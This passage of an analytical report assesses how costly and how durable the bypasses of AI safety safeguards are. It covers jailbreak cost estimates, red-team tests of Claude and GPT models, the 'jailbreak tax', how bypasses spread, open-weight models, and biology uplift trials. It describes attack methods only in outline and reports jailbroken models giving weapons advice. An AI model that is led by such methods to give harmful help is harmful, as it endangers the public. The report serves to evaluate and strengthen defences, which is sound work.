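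The $58 figure is what the researchers spent on the random search of Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be close variants. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first reliable one, shown by the higher figures in the last column. If that person skipped the quick screening and tested every attack thoroughly, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $719 to $954, roughly five to seven times as much as with screening. The price therefore depends a good deal on how the attacker tests, even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. None of these figures includes the work of building the toolkit.

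Even the weaker models were harder to break in biology. The random search found no universal jailbreak in that field for any of the four, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5. (FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every field, but the technical report contradicts this.) Ten of the expert's attacks had worked in biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3. The developer seems to have blocked those attacks but left the other four fields about as weak as before, or weaker. This fits the UK institute's view that safeguards are strong where a company has worked on them.

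### Testing Claude Fable 5 and its successors

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic set a modest target for the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which it expected to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* repeats the most quoted result, Anthropic's statement that a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Those hours appear to come from the public part of the bounty, in which people attacked a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, which works out at 36 seconds each. Two of the attempts succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successes. Contestants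 in both couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or go back a step after a block, restrictions that many real attackers wouldn't face.

The UK institute got further when it tested Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task. They still couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one when the model launched, though testing was continuing. The institute warned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

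Other testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, found a jailbreak that got Opus 4.8, running with similar safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the system to produce ransomware and failed. Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude with no refusal training. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5.

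Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports that Trajectory Labs had more difficulty. Its staff spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they produced an exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1, in which case it contributed very little. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan extracted useful information on two of 200 questions, both dual use.

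Anthropic hired many of these testers and decided what to publish, though it did publish the institute's partial success. The results are good evidence that Fable 5 and 5.1 are much harder to jailbreak than the models of a year or two earlier, but weaker evidence of how well they would resist a skilled team working for several months.

OpenAI has published less about the effort needed to bypass the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions continued internal and external testing but gives no figures for hours or dollars. Such figures would be useful because Astra has reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework, which makes a bypass worth more to an attacker.

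### Is a jailbroken model still fully capable?

An attacker who gets past the safeguards might still receive worse help than the model could give. Elaborate jailbreaks can force a model to decode a disguised request or keep up a role while it works on the problem, which can reduce its performance. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much jailbreaks reduce the performance of five Claude models. They took 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, and compared the models' scores on five multiple-choice science tests with and without each one. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score, as a sensible attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable,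 lost 7.7% with no limit on how long it could reason. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, while stronger ones could decode it and still had enough capability left to work on the answer.

The loss for a skilled adversary is probably even smaller than 7.7%, because they can choose which jailbreak to use. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers. The best was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that Davies and colleagues at the UK institute developed. It evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's test scores by only 2%. The attacks that evaded the classifiers best did not do more damage to the answers. Some older jailbreaks that rely on complicated encodings also got through fairly often, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

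Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, conclude that companies shouldn't count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. This is more believable because a large tax would make Anthropic's own case easier. The finding is limited, though, because choosing the right answer in a science test is much easier to measure than helping someone through months of laboratory work, and the loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. But the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its scores on public tests of hacking ability, according to Penligent, so a defender can hope for some loss on long tasks but can't rely on it.

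A jailbreak can also give an attacker less than the model's full capabilities if it only produces answers to single questions, as the UK institute's first jailbreak of Fable 5 did. The attacker would still have had to plan the operation and combine the answers, which would slow a novice far more than an experienced hacker.

### Why hours, dollars and success rates don't convert

These figures can be compared only roughly, by assuming a wage for the time spent. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the UK institute's seven hours would cost $700. That would place the biology safeguards it tested slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated $307 to $581 for the other fields, and far below the $14,200 for Fable 5.

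The two sums aren't comparable because the $700 pays a person to think of something new, while FAR.AI's figure covers computing for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A person with a good idea may need very few queries. If none of the techniques in a toolkit works on a model, spending ten times as much on them may achieve nothing.

Hours spent on different attacks aren't directly comparable. The public bounty hunters found two narrow jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, while the UK institute took a few hours to find one that worked on single questions in several areas of hacking. The institute's staff were specialists, and they counted an answer to a question as progress, whereas the bounty paid only for completed tasks. Knowing how long a safeguard held is not much use without knowing who attacked it, what access they had and what they counted as success.

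A success rate alone doesn't show how much persistence would help an attacker. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5. If every attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success after 59 attempts at one task, and the safeguard would do little more than delay it. If the attacker instead always succeeded on the easiest 5% of tasks and never on the rest, repeating the attempts would gain nothing. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

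GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% also doesn't show whether each jailbreak attempt had the same independent chance of success or whether Astra resists whole families of jailbreaks that used to work. If the chances were equal and independent, an attacker who needed an average of between two and three tries against GPT-5.6 Sol would need about twelve against Astra, which would take a few minutes. The improvement would then matter mainly because nine or ten extra failures give a monitoring system more chances to notice and close the account. If Astra instead resists whole families of jailbreaks, the improvement is much more valuable.

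Success rates also depend on which requests testers choose. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the same model in biology. The prompts were different, and the safeguards may have been too, since SecureBio tested the model before its release. Either result alone could easily mislead readers about how well GPT-5.6 Sol is defended.

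### What a failed search can show

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a standard statistical calculation. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. An attacker drawing from the same collection would then need more than 330 attempts on average, and multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives an amount in dollars.

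This is a lower limit on an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, someone who spent a tenth of the average would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding one that worked. More importantly, the limit covers only attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's collection. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

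Other tests suggest that this omission is large. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attempts. Fixed attacks that disguise the request almost always failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. Similarly, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 before launch and got no harmful answers to single cyber requests. The UK institute's specialists, however, used their own methods and got some within hours.

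Tests of GPT-5.6 produced both kinds of result. The UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and FAR.AI found none in July. OpenAI had blocked the institute's attacks in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. The institute's experts could also invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's toolkit could only recombine old ones.

In a two-month trial of Anthropic's first classifiers, outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions, and found none. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so in February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online with a challenge of eight questions. Within about a week, four people had got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The second version was less strict, so this doesn't clearly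 show that the first could have been broken. But it does show that 3,000 hours of failed attempts on one system can be weak evidence about the security of a slightly different one. Anthropic still thought the classifiers were good enough to use and, as Timm and colleagues note, deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Testing cannot set a lower bound on the skill, time or money that a bypass would take using a method nobody has thought of yet. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did not exist when Anthropic ran that trial, and a year later it could evade the company's biology classifiers nearly every time. For the same reason, an attacker can infer from the 74 hours Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 that the methods it tried are probably a waste of time, but can infer much less about new methods. Amazon's researchers found the bypass of Fable 5 that led to the government's order within days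 of the model's launch, which had followed weeks of testing.

New safeguards can also make an old method harder to use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak, found by government testers, that led the company to rethink its defences instead of only fixing that vulnerability. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying to use Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the cyber safeguards built for Fable 5. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

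## Can a novice borrow an expert's bypass or switch to a weaker model?

A novice who can't defeat a safeguard might still get around it by using a bypass that an expert has already found or by switching to a model with weaker safeguards. If either is easy, a safeguard that stops only novices won't stop them for long. Borrowing a bypass is harder when a company runs the model on its own computers and promptly repairs the safeguards. Switching is easier, but it only helps if the other model is capable enough for the task.

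### The argument from copy protection

The best-known version of the borrowing argument comes from Biddle, England and colleagues, who asked in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) whether technical locks could stop people from sharing copies of music and films. They assumed that some users will always obtain a popular song or film in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link these people. Under those assumptions, even a strong lock fails, because once one expert has opened it, everyone else can download the result, including the average customer, who couldn't have opened the lock.

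Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft called this problem "break once, break everywhere". A system has this problem if what one person learns by breaking their own copy lets everyone else break theirs. DVDs were the standard example. The code that undid their encryption spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing such code a crime.

A hosted model, which its owner runs and customers reach over the internet, seems to have the same problem. All customers face much the same safeguards, so a jailbreak that works from one account will probably work from another. But someone with a jailbreak still needs the company's model for every question, unlike someone with an unlocked film, who no longer needs the studio. The company can change the safeguards for all its customers at once and search its records for the jailbreak. Satellite television is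 a closer comparison than DVDs. Biddle and colleagues describe broadcasters that changed their encryption keys every few seconds, so a stolen key was of little use unless thieves could pass it on very quickly.

The original argument does apply to a model's answers. If someone extracts complete and correct instructions and posts them online, fixing the model won't remove them. This matters most for harms that a person can cause by following fixed instructions, and less for long projects in which things go wrong and the person has to keep asking for help, because they then need a bypass that still works.

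Biddle and colleagues concluded that a lock's effectiveness depends on how fast copies travel. Even a sophisticated lock achieves nothing if copies reach everyone instantly, but if people share only within small, isolated groups, even a lock with the DVD's weakness is highly effective. Most real cases are somewhere in between. For a hosted model, the outcome depends on whether the bypass spreads faster than the company repairs it. Suppose one person has a jailbreak and the number of people who know it doubles every two days. Then 32 people will know it if the company repairs the weakness on day 10, and about 33,000 will if the repair takes until day 30.

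### What makes a bypass spread

People are more likely to pass on a universal jailbreak than a narrow one, because it is useful to anyone with a harmful request in the field it covers. For a novice to borrow it, it also has to be easy to reuse. Some jailbreaks are a block of text that anyone can paste, while others need constant adjustment. The professionals at Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt their own jailbreak when Anthropic changed the safeguards it was designed for, and a novice who had borrowed the earlier version would have been stuck.

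Publication helps a bypass spread, but it also lets the developer learn what to fix. A developer that finds a jailbreak on a public forum can test it the same day and train a classifier to block it, whereas a film studio gains little from learning that its film has leaked. A secret jailbreak may therefore last much longer, but it reaches fewer people. Biddle and colleagues expected that legal pressure would push file sharers back into groups of friends, and that popular files would still spread between groups through a few well-connected people. Jailbreaks could spread the same way, in which case a novice who knows nobody in those groups would probably get one late, if at all.

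Reporting a weakness privately gives the developer a head start on fixing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. The weakness was in only one layer, and versions with all their safeguards on refused these requests throughout. The testers told OpenAI on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated version with classifiers off refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on November 17, so the repair came before any customer could have used the weakness.

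The same approach has worked outside language models. Researchers found that AI could redesign proteins to get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. Microsoft and its partners distributed a fix and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted it.

Bug bounties, such as the one Anthropic ran for Fable 5, give an expert who wants money or recognition a reason not to publish a bypass immediately. They probably have little effect on an expert who wants to cause harm or can sell the bypass for more, and a developer can't tell how many people found a bypass and chose not to report it.

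### Automated search

Software could let a novice borrow an expert's method of finding bypasses instead of a single bypass. Repairs would then be less effective, since the novice could search again whenever the company blocked the last result. The ingredients for bypasses are easy to get. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some successful jailbreaks came from parts posted on public forums and code repositories, which a person could find with about fifteen minutes of web searching.

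Finding the parts is much easier than building a system that combines them, tests the results and recognises a useful answer. FAR.AI's researchers built such a system and withheld some of the attacks. But only one competent person has to build and release such a toolkit. After that, a novice would need enough technical ability to run it and enough money to pay for the queries. These cost a few hundred dollars for the two weaker models in FAR.AI's tests.

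The novice would also have to avoid notice. An automated search for a bypass takes less skill, but it sends many harmful requests, most of which fail. A company that watches for this can close the account long before the search succeeds. An expert who needs only a few careful attempts is harder to spot.

### Switching to another model

Trying a different chatbot takes a few minutes. If one model refuses a request, FAR.AI expects the attacker to try several others until they give up, get caught or find one that complies. Its tests suggest that an attacker who wants help with hacking would soon find it, because the safeguards on two of the four leading models took little effort to bypass. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type that other developers already defend against. The gap between the models therefore seems to come from how much each company has invested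 in safeguards, so the companies with weaker ones could close it.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was slower to respond to a jailbreak. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on BBC reporting, says that the security firm Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July. Both then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, published its findings on September 12, and heard nothing until the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month. Moonshot then began an internal review and told Mindgard that its models had a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests.

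Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would also give unrequested advice on other harmful topics. That would matter for a novice, who often doesn't know what to ask. But the article doesn't say whether the advice was correct or went beyond what a web search would find. Mindgard also has a commercial interest, since it sells this kind of testing. The findings are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but much poorer evidence that Kimi could have helped anyone build a weapon.

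A quicker reply would have solved only part of the problem, because Kimi is open-weight. F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a security company, points out that only the owner of a closed model can truly withdraw or repair it after release. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 worldwide for 18 days and bring it back with a retrained classifier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email, and can't change the copies people have downloaded since.

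For open-weight models, the copy-protection argument holds almost exactly as Biddle and colleagues made it. One skilled person can remove the refusals and upload the altered model for everyone else to download. Those who download it don't need a jailbreak or an account, and the developer sees none of their questions.

The main remaining obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A novice would have to rent several specialised machines or pay someone who already runs an altered copy, and either may leave records with another company. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers but are less capable.

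### How far behind are open-weight models?

In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to the latest estimate. That model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Lee and Barry of the research group Epoch AI combined test results into a single index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the estimate to October 16, 2026.

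The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller gap earlier in the year. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, the previous version of Z.ai's model, did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of four to seven months when the institute's simulated computer networks are included, along with the institute's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. The two groups used different tests and models, so the later, larger figure doesn't show that the gap is growing again.

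The gap in general ability looks smaller. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months from January to May 2026. On December 3, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

A model's general score can be a poor guide to a particular danger, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing the data is a more durable protection than refusal training, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. But someone with suitable data and computing power could still teach the model what was left out, and the coding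 skills it kept are already useful to a hacker.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for biology as of early December 2026. The closest is a test in OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025. Researchers trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as they could make it, using biology tasks and web browsing. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" level for biological risk. That was reassuring at the time, but the test covered only one model family, which is now well over a year old.

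The missing figure matters because, if biology is like the other fields, people can already download models as capable as the first one Anthropic thought needed biology classifiers. That model, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025, about 19 months ago, and every estimate of the gap above is much shorter than that. These open-weight models may not be good enough to help a novice build a weapon, since a company can add a safeguard before it is sure of the danger. But if they are, it is little comfort that they trail the leading models by a short gap.

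### Do blocked offenders go elsewhere?

People who call safeguards futile usually assume that a blocked attacker will use something else. Criminologists call this displacement and have looked for it for decades, because sceptics make the same argument about locks and police patrols.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or less rewarding, such as better security at cash machines. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for displacement, in which crime moves to places or targets that the measure didn't cover, or for the opposite, in which crime falls there too. About 26% of the checks found signs of displacement and 27% found signs of the opposite. The 26% is a share of the checks, not of the prevented crimes. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts,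 less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

Later research on policing is consistent with this. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) examined 78 tests of concentrating police on small, high-crime areas. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of them, and neighbouring areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer, although a few recent studies had found no effect, modest displacement or an increase in crime.

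These numbers are less reliable than they look. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the 2009 review counted anything "consistent with" displacement or its opposite, and that many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish either with confidence. *When Crime Moves* adds that only 40% of the studies in the 2019 review reported on displacement, and that journals may favour successful projects. The data may also miss offenders who move to another city or to a crime that few victims report.

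Even if the averages are right, a person who wants to misuse AI may not be an average offender. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* lists three things that make offenders more likely to switch: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and other opportunities close by. Chatbots meet the last two conditions, because another one is always available and works in much the same way. The model is the attacker's tool, so the most relevant checks are those for a change of method, and 11 of 49 (22%) found signs of one. Forty-nine checks isn't many, and none involved a tool as easy to replace as a chatbot.

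A closer comparison is the market for "booters", websites that charge a fee to knock another site offline by flooding it with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied the largest police operation against these services, which began in December 2022. The customers needed little skill and could easily find another provider. The study found that the operation reduced attacks worldwide for at most about six weeks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that such operations are still worthwhile because they waste the operators' time and make customers nervous. It says that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be a success.

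A city that prevents three-quarters of its burglaries has done very well, even if the most determined burglars carry on. Preventing the same share of biological attacks would be a much smaller success, because if one attack could kill thousands of people, the few who persist may account for most of the risk. The displacement studies are therefore a good reason to doubt that every blocked novice will switch, but they are weak evidence that the most dangerous ones won't.

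Some evidence suggests that determined people don't always switch to a model they can run in private. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse before its release and thought it showed state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. If he is right, people who could presumably have afforded to run an open-weight model in private chose Claude, even though Anthropic might be watching. They may have thought Claude was better, or they may have been careless. Anyone who chose a private copy would not appear in Anthropic's report, so these cases can't show how common switching is.

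### The weakest capable model

FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends greatly on the least protected of the leading models. This is persuasive when several models can do the same harmful task. If two well-protected models and one badly protected model can all find the same kind of software flaw, an attacker who is willing to switch needs only the third. Strengthening the safeguards on the first two will then stop mainly attackers who don't look for another model. If open-weight models can do the task, safeguards on hosted models can't keep the ability from someone who has the hardware to run an open-weight model and is willing to do so.

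But a badly protected model determines the overall level of protection only for tasks it can do. When a new ability first appears, perhaps only one or two closed models have it, so their safeguards are the ones that matter. This protection lasts until a less protected model catches up, and another company's hosted model could do so well before an open-weight one does. Current estimates for cybersecurity put open-weight models about half a year behind, so the protection would last at most about that long. Restraint like Moonshot's could extend that period, but one capable developer that didn't follow suit would be enough to end it.

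Half a year is useful if defenders can act in that time. In cybersecurity, they can use the leading models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but six months may not be enough. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical software flaws that came to light in October, and expects the rise in such discoveries to take a long time to level off, even with more people working on repairs. Biology is harder still, because developing a vaccine or equipping laboratories to detect a new disease usually takes longer than six months.

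## How much does AI help novices, and how much does it help experts?

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. Models help some people more than others, so researchers have to measure their effect on novices and experts separately. According to the best evidence, models from mid-2025 helped novices a lot with biology questions on a computer and at most modestly in a laboratory. Newer models probably help more. The evidence on experts is much more limited, but the most capable models already seem to save them a lot of time.

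### How an uplift trial works

Models now outscore specialists on some written virology tests. But these scores don't show what a person could do with the answers, so Anthropic argues for tests that involve real people. In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups the same task and let only one group use AI. They usually assign people at random so that the groups start out about equally able, and the difference in results estimates what the AI added. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone. If it does better alone than with a person, its users aren't getting all the help it could give.

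In a trial of how much AI helps people, the control group should have whatever they would use without AI, normally the internet without chatbots or AI-written search summaries. Removing the internet too would make AI look more useful than it is. But a comparison with the internet alone measures what AI as a whole adds. To measure what the safeguards on one company's model prevent, a trial would have to let the control group use open-weight models, since a blocked person could switch to one. The main trials so far haven't done this, so they may overstate what safeguarding a single model achieves.

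Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Volunteers may produce a written plan, which experts grade, or a physical result, such as a dish of living cells. Plans are much cheaper to test, but a plan that looks sound can fail in the laboratory for reasons the graders didn't notice.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% gives a ratio of 2, but so does a rise from one in a million to two in a million. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. They treat that as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible, although in a small trial it could also mean that the control group was unlucky.

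A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. If two people in 100 succeed without AI and four in 100 succeed with it, AI may have doubled the success rate, but the difference could easily be luck. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Researchers who want to call a model safe should first state the largest uplift they would tolerate, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

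### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a research group called Active Site ran the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

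The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The main outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received safety training but no training in laboratory skills. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

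The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured how much the models would help without that safeguard. The control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email and messaging for everyone, because a biologist could have helped participants more than any chatbot. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI before they learned which group they were in, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

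| Task | Successes with internet only (of 76) | Successes with AI (of 77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Main outcome (cells, DNA and virus) | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

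Every interval includes 1, so each result is compatible with the AI having made no difference. The interval for the main outcome is so wide that the AI could have cut completions by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Fewer than 7% of the control group did, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

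The partial results mostly favour AI. People who used it grew cells about six days sooner, on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the control group grew cells. That difference is statistically significant, but the researchers tested several tasks separately, so one significant result could be due to chance.

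Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned analyses.

The upper end of that estimate is the most useful part for safety. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the trial as giving some confidence that there was no large effect. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't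 rule out a twofold uplift.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. It was harder in other ways, because a real novice could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. Participants may also have used the AI badly. One of the trial's senior authors points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though pictures might have helped the models work out what had gone wrong (METR, 2026).

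### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of what had gone wrong, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), based on participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at DNA assembly, the only individual task in which the AI group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. A person can do this entirely on a computer, so AI should have been good at it.

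Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their final attempts and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That leaves 17 people who might have failed through lack of manual skill. In the original analysis that number seemed to be 44, because 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

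With better advice, the AI group might have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate about 1.8 times the control group's. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people in the group would have started with a workable plan and that 41% would have succeeded. It is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the hands-on work.

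Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with poorly written questions, which should help novices in particular, since they often don't know which details to include. These findings are a good reason to expect more uplift if somebody repeats the trial with current models, but they can't show how much more, because they are about the quality of advice.

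### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye that cells are unhealthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge and usually learn it from a mentor and by practice. Many people have argued that the need for it protects society from novices with chatbots, because a model can supply instructions but not experience. The headline result of the Active Site trial seemed to support this view strongly, but the reanalysis removes much of that support. About half of the people who requested materials for DNA assembly never had a workable plan, so the trial couldn't test whether they had the manual skill to carry one out.

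Growing cells was also easier than this view implies. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement, but 55% of the control group managed it with no teacher and no AI. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some tacit knowledge seems easy to learn from videos, and if so, safeguards on a language model can't stop people from learning it.

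Hands-on skill still matters. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 failed anyway, and only 18% of the AI group produced the harmless virus. But a lack of hands-on skill seems to be one obstacle among several, and better advice can remove some of the others. Relying on it as the main protection against novices would be a mistake, particularly as models improve.

Professional scientists use AI a lot, but it also seems to help them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

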